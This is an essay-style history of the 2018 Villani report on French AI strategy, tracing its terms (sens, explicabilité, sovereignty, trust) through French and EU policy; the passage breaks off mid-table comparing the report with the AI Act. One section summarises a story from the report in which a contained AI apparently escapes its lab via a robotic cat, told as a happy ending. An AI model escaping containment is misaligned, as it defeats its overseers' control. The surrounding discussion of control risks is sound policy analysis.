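# The 2018 Villani report, "Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle", and its vocabulary in French and European AI policy

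## The mission of 2017 and 2018 and the meaning of the title

*Donner un sens à l'intelligence artificielle* is a report on artificial intelligence (AI) policy that Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of the French parliament, gave to the French government in March 2018. It came out alongside AI for Humanity, President Emmanuel Macron's national AI strategy. The official English edition is titled *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which is not an exact translation. The report's vocabulary matters because French and European officials continued to use similar terms when writing about AI, whether or not they took them from Villani.

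### The mission and its sources

Villani, a mathematician, won the Fields Medal in 2010 and ran the Institut Henri Poincaré in Paris from 2009 to 2017. By the time of the report he was deputy for Essonne, south of Paris. Prime Minister Édouard Philippe gave him the mission, which ran from 8 September 2017 to 8 March 2018. It was originally meant to last four months, but in April 2018 Villani told OPECST, the French parliament's office for assessing science and technology, that the subject had proved too complex for that. He added that the extra two months had let his team work closely with the government before Macron announced the strategy (OPECST, *Compte rendu n° 14*, 2018). The government therefore knew the proposals well before publication, and some of the overlap between the report and the strategy probably comes from that joint work.

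Six people wrote the report with Villani. Marc Schoenauer was a machine-learning researcher at INRIA, the national institute for computer science, and Bertrand Rondepierre was an engineer at the defence procurement agency. The other four (Yann Bonnet, Charly Berthet, Anne-Charlotte Cornut and François Levin) came from the Conseil national du numérique, a council that advises the government on digital policy. According to the biographies in Villani (2018), Bonnet had helped to lead the council's work on the *loyauté* of online platforms. The report also applies the term *loyauté* to algorithms, meaning that a program does only what it is supposed to do.

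*Sommet sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Cassard, 2019), an account of the launch, reports that the team heard 450 people in France and abroad and that 1,600 took part in an online consultation. Villani's foreword mentions "thousands" of citizens, which seems high. The people heard included Yann LeCun of Facebook's AI laboratory and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, as well as trade unionists from the CGT and members of La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights group.

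In the foreword Villani also names the earlier French reports on which the team relied:

- *France IA*, which Axelle Lemaire had launched as secretary of state for digital affairs. The date of its presentation was 21 March 2017, according to Panthéon-Sorbonne's *Chronologie des principales actions des autorités publiques françaises sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2022).
- OPECST's own report of the same month, by de Ganay and Gillot (2017), *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée*. The title asks for an AI that is under control, useful and demystified.
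- A 2017 report on automation by the employment council, COE, which estimated that 10 per cent of jobs were at risk of disappearing and that half of all jobs could be more than 50 per cent automated. Villani's chapter on work also takes from it four marks of a task that a machine could do: no flexibility, no need to adapt, no problem-solving and no social interaction.
- A December 2017 report on the ethics of algorithms by the data protection authority, CNIL.

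Sources disagree about the day of publication. Besse, Garivier and colleagues (2018), in *Un bref aperçu du rapport Villani 2018*, date the report to 28 March and Macron's speech to the 29th. A press article, Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Intelligence artificielle*, also puts the handover on the 28th. A law firm's note, Simmons & Simmons' *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), gives the release date as Thursday 29 March, the day Villani presented the report at the Collège de France in Paris. The back cover has only "Mars 2018". Villani most likely handed the text over on the 28th and presented it to the public on the 29th, which would explain the two dates.

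The report has six parts. Part 1 sets out an economic policy built around data, and Part 2 proposes a network of research institutes, with more computing power and better pay for researchers. Part 3 concerns work and training, Part 4 ecology, Part 5 ethics, and Part 6 diversity and access to rights and public services. Five annexes cover education, health, agriculture, transport, and defence and security. Villani told OPECST that the words experimentation, sharing and sovereignty run through all six parts.

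### Three senses of one word

The French noun *sens* can mean a direction, as in *sens unique* (one-way), or a meaning. Villani told OPECST that the team chose the title for this ambiguity. The introduction defines the phrase: "Donner un sens, c'est-à-dire donner un cap, une signification et des explications" (to give a heading, a meaning and explanations; *cap* is the word for a ship's course). The first two are ordinary senses of the noun. The third is more loosely related, in that explaining a thing helps others make sense of it.

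In the sentence just before, Villani gives this task to the State. He argues that the market alone will not keep France and Europe independent, and that European governments too often apply open-market rules when their competitors do not. In his view, Europe already resembles a "digital colony" in many respects, a phrase he borrows from a 2013 parliamentary report by Catherine Morin-Desailly. He then proposes a set of policies for each meaning of "sens".

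*Cap* covers industrial policy. Villani picks four priority sectors (health, ecology, transport, and defence and security) because, he argues, they serve the general interest, could give France and Europe a comparative advantage, and need the State to organise them. He proposes innovation competitions and wider circulation of data, since a handful of very large companies hold most of the useful data. *Cap* also includes money for public research, which he writes was losing researchers to private firms every week, and the demand that AI use as little energy as possible.

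*Signification* starts from the claim that AI is not an end in itself. Working with machines can be alienating or liberating, and Villani wants what he calls *complémentarité capacitante* (enabling complementarity), a division of work that develops human abilities and relieves people of machine-like tasks. Under the same heading he discusses inclusion, arguing that AI should reduce inequality, help people obtain their rights, and draw more women into digital professions. He also warns against a society of "black boxes", systems whose inner workings nobody can follow.

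The block under *explications* is the shortest. Its proposals are public explanation, with a large role for the media, and research on *explicabilité* (explainability), meaning whether a system's decision can be explained in terms people can understand. The division is not very tidy, because black boxes fall under meaning while research on explainability, an obvious remedy for them, falls under explanation.

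This third sense also has a documented French predecessor. Villani wants to explain AI to the public to "demystify" it, and de Ganay and Gillot's report from a year earlier has the word *démystifiée* in its title. He acknowledged to OPECST that his colleagues had already insisted on explanation and that his team was doing so again.

In September 2019, a senator misquoted the title when introducing Villani to a hearing as the author of "Donner du sens à l'Intelligence artificielle" (OPECST, *Compte rendu n° 53*, 2019). *Donner du sens* is the everyday idiom for making something meaningful, and it loses the sense of direction. In *Une intelligence (artificielle) sans imagination*, the artist Grégory Chatonsky asks what can give AI a *sens* if not a culture, and why there is no policy for the arts. Villani mentions culture in the introduction, but only among the sectors he leaves out to keep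 the report digestible. That is a fair editorial reason, though it seems inconsistent with his remark a few pages earlier that the alliance of fiction and research is probably the essence of AI.

### What the English edition changes

The English introduction has no counterpart to the defining sentence. It moves directly from the need to "provide a meaning to the AI revolution" to the policies, and uses "a meaningful AI" three times where the French has *donner un sens*.

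| French opening | Literal sense | Official English |
|---|---|---|
| "Donner un sens, c'est tout d'abord donner un cap" | To give a *sens* is first to set a course | "A meaningful AI implies that we know the way forward" |
| "Donner un sens, c'est également donner une signification" | It is also to give a meaning | "another way to say that it is not an end in itself" |
| "Donner un sens c'est enfin expliquer" | It is, lastly, to explain | "A meaningful AI finally implies that AI should be explainable" |

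The first row loses the most in translation. The English word "meaningful" does not suggest a direction, so a reader who does not know the French phrase cannot see why a meaningful AI should lead to four industrial sectors. The translation also changes the grammar, because *donner un sens* describes something that somebody does to the development of AI, while "meaningful" describes a quality that the technology has or lacks.

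The English version also changes who must provide the meaning. The French has the State, while the English has "we have to provide a meaning". The evidence that this was meant to soften French statism for foreign readers is thin. The English keeps the sentence that reaffirms the role of the State, a few lines above, and the back cover of the French edition defines *sens* a second time using *il nous faut* ("we must") rather than naming the State. The team seems to have treated the two phrasings as interchangeable.

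The cuts in content are larger. The English contents page lists the six parts and a page on the mission, but not the five annexes, which take up more than forty pages in French, or the lists of people heard and contributions received. The English introduction also lacks the closing paragraph that announces the annexes. In Part 4, Villani still refers readers to the missing sections on agriculture and transport, so whoever shortened the book evidently did not revise such references. Anyone who knows the report only in English has therefore not seen its fuller proposals on defence or health.

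The English edition also omits the science fiction. The French edition has five interludes headed *Dans l'imaginaire*, with stories by Anne-Caroline Paucot and Olivier Paquet. The English contents page lists none, and Part 5 directly follows Part 4, whereas the French edition has a story between them. The English foreword still thanks both writers for letting the team include their work.

One of the lost stories, Paquet's "Impulsion naturelle", bears on AI safety. A robotics researcher named Julie visits a guarded laboratory in Paris where colleagues are letting an AI called Novice develop without guidance. Under the precautionary principle, they forbid it any contact with the outside world. Julie jokes that they must fear it will exterminate humanity, and that she too would have murderous urges after months locked in a laboratory. As everyone laughs, the eyes of her robotic cat turn from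 blue to violet, the colour of Novice's indicator lights. That evening the cat refuses to go indoors and plays her the sound of the sea. Later, on the Atlantic coast, it helps an oyster farmer find out what is wrong with his water. Paquet never states that Novice has escaped containment, but the violet eyes strongly suggest it, and the story ends happily.

### The Singularity and the everyday algorithm

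Outside the report's fiction, Villani is dismissive of such scenarios. In the introduction he lists "the myth of the Singularity", the hypothetical point at which machines improve themselves beyond human understanding or control, among the stories and fears that new applications feed, along with transhumanism and the omnipotence of AI. He objects to the Singularity's role in the politics of the field, without arguing against the hypothesis itself. The people who build AI have taken up these ideas, Silicon Valley still sets the tone, and its dominance encourages the belief that technology can follow only one path. A country that believes this has nothing left to decide and can only follow. Setting the Singularity aside is thus part of the same argument as the title, since only a government that rejects determinism can set a course.

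Part 5 gives a more practical reason. Villani writes there that the ethical debate has settled on the algorithms of daily life, which arrange news feeds, steer purchases or plan a training session, rather than on "purely speculative" considerations about existential threats. He cites the researchers Kate Crawford and Cathy O'Neil to argue that these systems do not treat everyone equally, and that they already affect access to information, jobs and credit without anyone seeing how. The English edition sounds a little more dismissive because it puts "existential threats" in quotation marks, which the French does not.

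Villani was blunter in person. He told OPECST that the danger "for now and for a long time" came from economic practices that widen inequality, deliberate manipulation of the kind that Cambridge Analytica seemed to have attempted with voters, and clumsy use of AI in key sectors, not from the Singularity or an AI that becomes autonomous. He did worry that technology might one day control people's actions, but he expected this to happen because humans put chains on themselves without thinking and fight one another with each new weapon.

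He also said that all the experts working on the subject in Europe, including world authorities such as LeCun, shared this view. This claim was too strong. LeCun worked in New York, so the claim was not really confined to Europe, and Russell, whom the team had heard from and who spoke at the launch, had argued publicly for several years that keeping highly capable machines under control was an unsolved problem.

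These texts support the objection that the strategy did not address the loss of control over advanced systems. Part 5 deals with human control only in particular uses. For predictive policing, Villani wants a human to be answerable at every step of the reasoning. For autonomous weapons, he suggests that France study remote destruction and ways to abort a mission, while noting that many experts found human-level autonomy distant and hardly credible. No proposal concerns a general system that becomes too capable for its operators to correct.

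In 2018 it was reasonable to put everyday algorithms first, because their harms were visible and the law had few tools against them, but that did not justify leaving the other question out. The report already contained part of the case for including it. Villani concedes in Part 5 that nobody could guarantee in advance how a machine-learning system would behave, and that formal certification was still a research topic. His main answer is to audit systems afterward, which works only as long as people can still inspect a system and switch it off.

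## The vocabulary in French policy from 2018 to 2026

### The speech of 29 March 2018

At the end of the conference at the Collège de France, Macron announced the AI for Humanity strategy, with about €1.5 billion of public money over his five-year term. According to Cassard, its four aims were to build up research and talent, to open data so that French "champions" could emerge, to fund projects in sectors from health to mobility, and to set the terms of the political and ethical debate. These aims match Villani's chapters on research, data and ethics fairly well. The report also has chapters on work, ecology and inclusion, but none of these became an aim of the strategy.

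Villani's research proposals fared best, though Macron reduced the numbers. Villani had asked for four to six *instituts interdisciplinaires d'intelligence artificielle* (3IA), which would bring public and private researchers together, and Macron promised four or five. Villani also wanted to triple or quadruple the number of AI students, which Macron promised to double. The government set the budget itself. Villani explained a week later, in OPECST's *Présentation, ouverte à la presse, par M. Cédric Villani* (2018), that his team had made many cost calculations but deliberately published none, because the budget lines differed too much in size to be worth adding up. He seemed content with the result, since the *France IA* report of 2017 had proposed the same €1.5 billion over about ten years.

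Macron put more weight on national champions than the Villani mission had. In its official summary, *Le rapport Villani en 10 pages* (2018), the mission doubted that France and Europe necessarily needed a "European Google" to find a place in AI, and wanted them to invent their own model. Macron also called for a "GIEC" of AI, after the French acronym for the UN's climate panel, to provide independent expertise worldwide. France and Canada pursued this idea, and by September 2019 they had an agreement, with G7 support, to create the Global Partnership on AI.

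EPIC, an American privacy group, reported in *French President* (2018) that Macron had promised *Wired* magazine that the State would open its algorithms and that companies receiving public money would do so too. For transparency, Villani had relied more on *explicabilité* and on *auditabilité*, the possibility for outsiders to test a system. Macron's promise had narrowed by the time the national coordinator presented the strategy to parliament eighteen months later. The coordinator's slides included publishing the State's algorithms by default but did not mention those of subsidised companies.

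### Ethics or industry?

The digital trade body Syntec Numérique welcomed the plan in *Annonces du Président de la République sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2018) as an answer to one of its main demands. The technology writer Olivier Ezratty was much less impressed. In *Ce que révèle le Rapport Villani*, a post on his blog Opinions Libres, he praised the introduction and the attention to women in digital careers, but argued that the mission had worked out an ethics but neglected industry.

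Ezratty counted 135 proposals, of which 113 concerned the use of AI or the market for it in France. He argued that a digital firm needs a large, uniform market to become a world leader, and that France is too small and Europe too fragmented to provide one. He also argued that consumers buy a product for its benefits and discover the ethical problems later. If foreign firms win the market first, they bring their own practices, and France ends up with neither the ethics nor the industry. At the launch, Antoine Petit, the head of the national research centre CNRS, had similarly warned, to loud applause, that the French should not become specialists in ethics while the Chinese and Americans became specialists in business.

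Ezratty's argument is serious, but his count proves less than he wanted, because a government has most of its powers at home and so most of its proposals will be domestic. He and Villani also disagreed about what those powers can do. Villani told OPECST that American and Asian innovators profit from public contracts, often reserved for national firms, while Europe acts naively. Ezratty thought the French State was such a difficult customer that selling to it was the most dangerous trap a start-up could fall into.

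His other arguments were weaker. He thought the concern with explainability was overdone because nobody explains the decisions of ordinary software either, such as when a bank refuses a card abroad, but that example is at least as good a reason to require explanations from banks. He also mistook the subjects of the annexes (education, health, agriculture, transport and defence) for the four priority sectors in which Villani hoped to lead the world.

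One of Ezratty's objections has held up. He called research on general AI an elephant in the room, because DeepMind was working on it and about to open a laboratory in Paris, yet Villani proposed no French research on the subject or on the ethical questions it raises.

Villani answered some related criticisms before OPECST. A member of the public asked whether France could hope to lead while helping American and Asian giants set up there. Villani saw no contradiction, arguing that the companies' interest showed France had talent and that protectionism would waste this advantage. But he also warned that their laboratories would draw away French researchers unless public research improved. When a deputy, Marie-Noëlle Battistel, said the report covered software too little and asked about industry, he replied that most of the added value in AI came from data and experiments. This underrated computing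 power, although he had himself estimated that Europe trailed the United States by tens of billions of dollars in hardware investment.

### The coordinator's version

Bertrand Pailhès, the national coordinator, had to turn all this into administrative work. Villani had recommended such a post. In OPECST's *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d'intelligence artificielle* (2019), Villani describes the result as a large Excel table with some sixty carefully updated rows.

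Pailhès began by renaming the strategy "IA pour l'Humanité", partly because of the law on the use of French, though the ministries kept the English logo. He then gave it two main objectives, to keep the economic value of AI in France and to develop an ethical European model. Villani had built much of his report around protecting sovereignty and improving living and working conditions. Pailhès told the hearing that these were also important, but "sans doute moins centraux" (probably less central).

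The budget followed the same order. Research received about €700 million, defence about €400 million and the economy about €290 million. Initially, about 10 per cent went to public services, including health. All the research actions had started, and an international jury had helped choose four institutes, in Grenoble, Nice, Paris and Toulouse. On employment and continuing training, the government was still at the diagnosis stage, with one in-depth study in the Hauts-de-France region. Work on ecology had not got much further. Villani's terms *complémentarité capacitante* and *désautomatisation* (leaving machine-like tasks to machines) do not appear in Pailhès's presentation.

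Villani's four priority sectors survived better. Pailhès asked the institutes to take a position on each of them, and told Villani that he had concentrated public action where the report recommended. He also credited the report with a provision of the PACTE law, on business growth, that lets public researchers work part-time for private companies. Villani asked whether the provision had slowed the loss of researchers to foreign laboratories. Pailhès had no figures, but his impression was that the "haemorrhage" was less severe than in March 2018. He defended welcoming Google, Facebook and DeepMind, arguing that researchers who join them in Paris may later found a company there or return to public research, and are less likely to do so after moving to California.

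### An ethics committee and a laboratory on work

Villani proposed an independent ethics committee for AI, modelled on the CCNE, the national committee for bioethics. In April 2018 the government had not yet decided between a separate body and a new chamber of the CCNE. By September 2019 it had settled on an eighteen-month pilot inside the CCNE, starting with autonomous vehicles, medical diagnosis and conversational agents. Pailhès favoured caution because bioethics brings together research and medicine, while these three subjects involve quite different people, and he did not think AI scientists should prescribe the ethics for all of them.

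The pilot committee started work in December 2019 under the computer scientist Claude Kirchner, and the government made it permanent in 2024. It covers *éthique du numérique* (digital ethics), which is wider than AI. The Villani report was probably one of several influences on the committee, since Pailhès presented the pilot as a way to carry out recommendations from "different reports".

It is less clear whether LaborIA's founders took the idea from Villani. He had asked for a public laboratory on the transformation of work, and Ezratty had objected that the existing economic and social council could do the job. In November 2021 the labour ministry and INRIA founded LaborIA to study and test the effects of AI in workplaces. Its purpose is close to Villani's, but the employment council and France Stratégie, a government policy institute, had both studied AI and work by early 2018, and INRIA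 was already coordinating the research strategy.

### Health data and sovereignty

The Health Data Hub, a national platform that gives researchers access to health data, tested the language of sovereignty. Villani had told OPECST that France and Europe must *garder la main*, or stay in control, in a field that foreign powers dominated. He still accepted some foreign involvement. Access to data could vary with the case, and he thought it would be "criminal" to stop a foreign company from developing a revolutionary application where a vital interest was at stake.

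At the hearing of September 2019, Pailhès promised that the platform would have "un hébergement sous contrôle public" (hosting under public control), so that the State would control the whole infrastructure and all access to it. The platform used Microsoft's cloud instead. In October 2020 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, declined to suspend the platform but recognised a risk that American authorities might demand data from Microsoft. Health minister Olivier Véran then promised to leave Microsoft within two years, but the government missed that deadline. In December 2023 the data protection authority, CNIL, authorised a further health database on Microsoft's servers but regretted the lack of a suitable European host. The government opened a tender for an interim host in July 2025.

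Pailhès's figures help to explain the choice of Microsoft. OVH, the leading French cloud company, was one-twentieth the size of Amazon's cloud business and growing at the same rate, 30 per cent a year, so it was not catching up. To his knowledge, it also did not offer AI services at the level of Microsoft, Google or Amazon. Villani was pressing for the platform to move quickly and flexibly, which favoured a supplier that was ready. But he also told the hearing that the time of the "sovereign cloud" had passed and that France needed a doctrine of sovereignty over the whole chain of AI, including hosting, a standard that the arrangement with Microsoft failed to meet.

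### From ethics to trust

In 2018 Villani used *confiance* (trust) to mean something citizens feel. He expected them to trust the system and agree to share their data if the law protected it. Pailhès described European data protection in much the same way. However, one of his slides uses the phrase "IA de confiance", usually translated as "trustworthy AI", in an entry on the European Commission's group of experts. Trust here is a quality of the technology, and French officials later adopted this usage.

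According to the Ministère de la Culture, the second phase of the strategy began in 2022 and aimed to spread AI. Its technical priorities included AI that was *de confiance* (trustworthy), *frugale* (sparing with energy and data) and *embarquée* (embedded in devices such as cars). Frugality is close to Villani's thinking, as he had called for chips that use less power and warned against running the largest databases without asking whether it was worthwhile.

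Embedded AI looks more like an answer to Villani's critics. Ezratty had complained that the Villani report ignored component makers such as STMicroelectronics and the AI inside connected objects. Gattolin, Kern and colleagues then heard from the head of STMicroelectronics's French business and described the advantages of small embedded systems in their 2019 Senate report, *La stratégie européenne pour l'intelligence artificielle*.

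The headings of the strategy changed as follows. Those for the third phase, which began in 2025, come from the trade publication ActuIA.

| Stage | Headings |
|---|---|
| Macron, March 2018 | Talent; open data; funding and projects; political and ethical debate |
| Pailhès, September 2019 | Talent; diffusion; ethics |
| Second phase, from 2022 | Diffusion, with trustworthy, frugal and embedded AI |
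| Third phase, from 2025 | Infrastructure; training; applications; trustworthy AI |

Ethics was a separate heading until 2019, and trustworthy AI later replaced it. A debate about ethics can end in a decision not to build something, whereas trustworthiness is usually a condition a product has to meet before people will use it.

The tone also became more competitive. The French government's 2024 press release, *L'IA comme un accelerateur et un differentiateur d'innovation*, credited the first phase with putting French AI "en ordre de bataille" (in battle order). It also announced nine "IA Clusters", an English label that omitted the word "interdisciplinary" from the institutes' name.

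Two months earlier, an official commission led by the economist Philippe Aghion and the technology executive Anne Bouverot had published *IA : notre ambition pour la France*. It proposed spending €5 billion a year for five years and making France a major centre of computing power, whereas Villani had put data first. But its call for a national effort to raise awareness of AI recalls his third sense of *donner un sens*, to explain.

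The Cour des comptes, the national audit court, published its assessment of the strategy in November 2025. It found progress in research and training, but said AI had spread too slowly through the wider economy and public services. Pailhès had already told parliament in 2019 that the government had no major instrument for that part of the plan.

*Faire de la France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), by the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, echoes Villani's concern with human control. In the foreword, Prime Minister François Bayrou hopes for a debate open to all citizens, so that AI can serve men and women who are "maîtres de leur destin" (masters of their destiny). He names as his inspiration the novelist Georges Bernanos, who attacked obedience and irresponsibility in *La France contre les robots*. The first chapter begins by claiming that the strategy, which it credits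 the President with launching, has made France "une championne de l'IA" (a champion of AI).

France hosted an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Macron, 2025) opens with a few words of French before the President tells the audience that he will switch to English, in contrast to Pailhès's correction of the strategy's name. The summit declaration, whose French text is on the Gendarmerie nationale's website, calls for AI to be "ouverte à tous, inclusive, transparente, éthique, sûre, sécurisée et digne de confiance". The list includes Villani's themes of inclusion and transparency but omits explainability. The declaration covers only civilian uses, whereas Villani had made defence a priority.

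### Official terms and extreme risk

The French government publishes official lists of technical terms in the *Journal officiel*, and State services must use these terms. The list of 9 December 2018 covers AI and shares ordinary technical vocabulary with the report, such as *apprentissage automatique* (machine learning). It also defines *intelligence artificielle*, although Villani had told OPECST that nobody should look for a clear definition. The official definition describes a field that studies and imitates the mechanisms of thought to assist or replace human activities. It therefore leaves open whether AI should assist or replace them, the choice that most concerned Villani in his chapter on work.

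Officials did not always follow the list. It recommends *dialogueur* or *agent de dialogue* for a chatbot, but Pailhès still used *agent conversationnel* in 2019, and the ethics committee used the same term in the title of its 2021 opinion.

The language of extreme risk took longer to enter French policy. In January 2019, Gattolin and colleagues placed general AI "au stade de fiction" and traced European fears of it to Judaeo-Christian culture and the Oedipus complex. They also reported that Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, who chaired the CNRS ethics committee, worried that such fears distracted people from the real ethical questions. At the hearing that September, Villani worried about speed. He cited the Chinese AI specialist Kai-Fu Lee, who was telling audiences around the world that China would win the AI race and that regulation had paralysed Europe. Villani wanted the government to measure French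 progress against that of its rivals. He did not discuss the loss of control over AI, which he had played down the year before.

By 2025 the foreign ministry was using different language. After the Paris summit, a France Diplomatie memo on AI listed anticipating the "risques les plus extrêmes" (the most extreme risks) among the safety and security issues that require international action. But the accompanying examples are more familiar: $12 billion of fraud in 2023 to which generative AI had reportedly contributed, and a deepfake that cost a Hong Kong company $26 million.

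The government had also announced INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security, on 31 January 2025. It is a network of existing bodies, including INRIA and the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, run jointly by the Prime Minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry. Villani had wanted outsiders to be able to audit systems, and INESIA gives the State some capacity to do so. It also covers systemic risks to national security, which hardly figured in his discussion of everyday algorithms.

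*Alignement*, in the sense of making an AI system's aims match human intentions, has so far been less established in French policy. In 2018 Villani used the word for the shared interests of the Chinese state and Chinese companies, and in 2019 Pailhès used it for the fit between French and European strategies. The technical sense came from the EU AI Act of 2024, in a recital on problems of control.

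## The vocabulary in European policy from 2018 to 2026

Villani wrote for European as well as French policymakers. His subtitle calls for a French and European strategy, and a week after publication *Europe trapped in the artificial intelligence paradox*, in European Scientist, noted the report's "cross-European aims". Many of the report's words later appeared in EU texts, but that alone is weak evidence of influence, because several groups in Europe were writing about AI at the same time and all of them knew the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. Better evidence would be an EU text that cites the report, or a person who worked on both. If both texts took a word from an earlier source, that source can explain the match without French influence.

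### What the Commission cited

The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, the EU's first AI strategy, came out on 25 April 2018, four weeks after Macron's speech. Agence Europe's *Commission paves way for artificial intelligence* began "After France, it is now the turn of the European Commission". The Commission cites the Villani report once, as news about France and not as a source for its own ideas. In a passage on the member states, it notes that France had presented a strategy "building on the Villani report", and then describes German and Finnish efforts.

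For ethics, the officials named other sources. They wanted the future EU guidelines to build on the work of the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, the Commission's advisory body, which had published a statement on AI on 9 March. They also listed the Asilomar principles, the draft Montréal Declaration and ten principles from UNI Global Union, a trade union federation. They did not list Villani here, although they cited him two pages later.

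The Commission's passage on explainability resembles Villani's, more likely because both drew on the GDPR than because the Commission borrowed from Villani. Both wanted research that would help people understand why a system acts as it does. The Commission's passage comes shortly after a summary of the GDPR, which already entitled people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions, and Villani relied on the GDPR too.

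The two texts have similar but not identical ideas about work. The Commission wanted Europeans to learn skills that complement machines, such as critical thinking and creativity, and expected AI to enhance people's abilities. This is close to Villani's *complémentarité capacitante*, but his term is about how employers organise work. He also wanted new legislation on working conditions, while the Commission wrote mainly about training people to adapt.

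The Commission also left out the word "sovereignty", one of Villani's main terms. It warned only that the EU could become "a consumer of solutions developed elsewhere".

The European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), published in December, does not mention Villani, though it lists France as one of five countries with a dedicated AI strategy. National officials had helped prepare the plan at meetings between June and November, so French officials had a chance to introduce Villani's ideas. Its priorities include health, transport and security, as Villani's did, but most governments would have chosen these. The plan's annex, the European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), calls for "ethics by design", which Villani had also proposed. The Commission based it on the GDPR, which already required data protection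 by design. The annex also mentions "strategic autonomy in AI", which is close to Villani's idea of sovereignty, but "strategic autonomy" was already a standard phrase in EU defence policy.

### Trustworthy AI and explicability

In 2018 the Commission appointed 52 experts, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, to write its ethics guidelines. *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) made trustworthy AI the group's "north star". In April the Commission had written about trust and "responsible AI", but by 7 December its plan had a heading on "trustworthy AI technologies". The term therefore seems to have become established in the second half of 2018, probably among the experts and the officials who worked with them.

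The draft gave trustworthy AI two components, an ethical purpose and technical robustness. The final guidelines of April 2019 made lawfulness a separate component. The experts also had a commercial reason for using the term, since they expected trust to speed up AI adoption and give Europe a distinctive brand. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, objected in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that industry had invented trustworthy AI as a marketing story.

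The experts wrote in the draft that AI is "not an end in itself", the same phrase the English edition of Villani's report uses to explain "meaningful". But the phrase is common, and they did not cite him for it.

The origin of "explicability" is much better documented. The experts note in a footnote that the usual term in the literature is "explainability", and they credit "explicability" to *AI4People*, a 2018 paper by the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues. Floridi's team started from four principles of medical ethics (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice) and added explicability as a fifth, covering both intelligibility (how a system works) and accountability (who is responsible for the way it works). *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, a later paper on medical AI, points out that the idea already had wide support under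 other names and that presenting it as a principle was new.

Floridi's team drew on six sets of principles:

- the Asilomar principles;
- the Montréal Declaration;
- the second version of *Ethically Aligned Design*, by the engineers' association IEEE;
- the statement by the Commission's ethics group;
- five principles from a House of Lords report;
- the tenets of the Partnership on AI, an industry-led body.

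None of these is French. Four of the paper's authors (Floridi, Raja Chatila, Virginia Dignum and Francesca Rossi) also sat on the expert group, so both a citation and shared authors connect the group's use of "explicability" to the paper.

The French version of the guidelines uses *explicabilité*, the same word as Villani, because French does not distinguish "explicability" from "explainability". The match comes from the translation, though it can lead French readers to think that the experts borrowed the word from him. The meanings also differ, since Villani treats responsibility separately from *explicabilité*.

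One person may link the report to the guidelines. The expert group included a Yann Bonnet, very probably the man who had worked on the Villani mission. He could have argued for the mission's ideas, but he was one of 52 members, and the draft attributes nothing to the report.

### Which words were distinctive?

A Canadian survey helps show how common Villani's vocabulary was. Gibert, Mondin and Chicoisne (2018), in *Portrait 2018 des recommandations internationales en éthique de l'IA*, compared seven documents for the team behind the Montréal Declaration: Villani's report and texts from the CNIL, the AI Now Institute, the IEEE, Google, the Asilomar conference and the House of Lords. They found 230 ethical recommendations and tagged them with key concepts, often several per recommendation.

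| Concept | Occurrences in the seven documents |
|---|---|
| Social and digital change | 96, including 63 on skills |
| Governance | 67, including 19 on democratic governance |
| Social justice | 62 |
| Sharing of responsibility | 47 |
| Transparency | 46 |
| Privacy | 29 |
| Security and integrity of systems | 22 |
| Influence, such as lobbying or manipulation | 17 |
| Environment | 15 |
| Freedoms | 11 |
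| Consent | 3 |

These figures are totals, with none given separately for Villani. Transparency and responsibility were clearly in common use, so their appearance in an EU text is little evidence of Villani's influence. The environment came up less often, and Gibert and colleagues found that Villani gave it the most space. They credited *loyauté* to the CNIL, whose December 2017 report also has *garder la main* in its title. Two of the most characteristic French expressions in this debate therefore appeared in an official report three months before Villani's. The CNIL had also proposed that public experts check algorithms. Both French reports treated data as a common good more readily than the House of Lords did.

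The researchers admit that other analysts might have tagged the recommendations differently. They left out economic proposals and had no tag for national sovereignty, so their table cannot show how distinctive the word "sovereignty" was. All their page references to the Villani report, which has more than 230 pages, fall between pages 14 and 23, so the researchers seem to have worked mainly from its introduction.

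They struggled to identify sharp contrasts between the seven texts. One of their explanations is that all came from rich Western countries with similar values. A larger study by Anna Jobin and colleagues in 2019 also found overlap. Of 84 sets of AI guidelines, 73 covered transparency, but only 14 covered sustainability.

Other academic work also suggests that the vocabulary came from a general discourse rather than a French source. In *Talking AI into Being* (2022), Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach compared the strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. All four presented AI as inevitable and disruptive but set out quite different national visions. Troels Krarup and Maja Horst argued in 2023 that EU policy on AI continued the Commission's older project of a digital single market. Agence Europe gave the opposite impression in 2018, that France led and Brussels followed.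 France did publish first, but the European Council had already asked the Commission for an AI policy in October 2017.

### From data commons to data spaces

In February 2020 the Commission published a data strategy and a White Paper on AI. The White Paper proposed an "ecosystem of excellence", an "ecosystem of trust" and binding rules for high-risk uses. It drew explicitly on the expert group's guidelines. The data strategy announced nine "common European data spaces" in areas such as health, mobility, energy and agriculture.

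The EU's "common data spaces" sound like Villani's *communs de la donnée* (data commons), but "common" in the EU phrase means shared across Europe. In a *commun*, a community decides how people may use its data. A data space is closer to a market with shared technical standards, where companies and public bodies can find and exchange data. The Commission's annex of December 2018 describes it as "a seamless digital area" for developing new products and services, and traces the idea to a Commission text of 25 April 2018. The Commission's 2019 *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2019)168* also presents common data spaces as a target for EU investment.

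The two ideas overlap in health. The 2018 plan proposed a database of cancer images that patients would donate, and the Data Governance Act of 2022 created a status for non-profit organisations that collect data for the general interest. Villani would probably have approved of both, but the CNIL had already suggested a research project built on data that citizens would retrieve from companies under the GDPR's right to portability.

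### The AI Act beside the report

The AI Act of 2024 turned several of these ideas into law. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those used in recruitment, credit and policing, as well as safety components of regulated products. "Providers" develop these systems and "deployers" use them.

| Subject | Villani, 2018 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Sworn public experts audit algorithms and data | Providers make high-risk systems clear enough for deployers to interpret (Article 13) |
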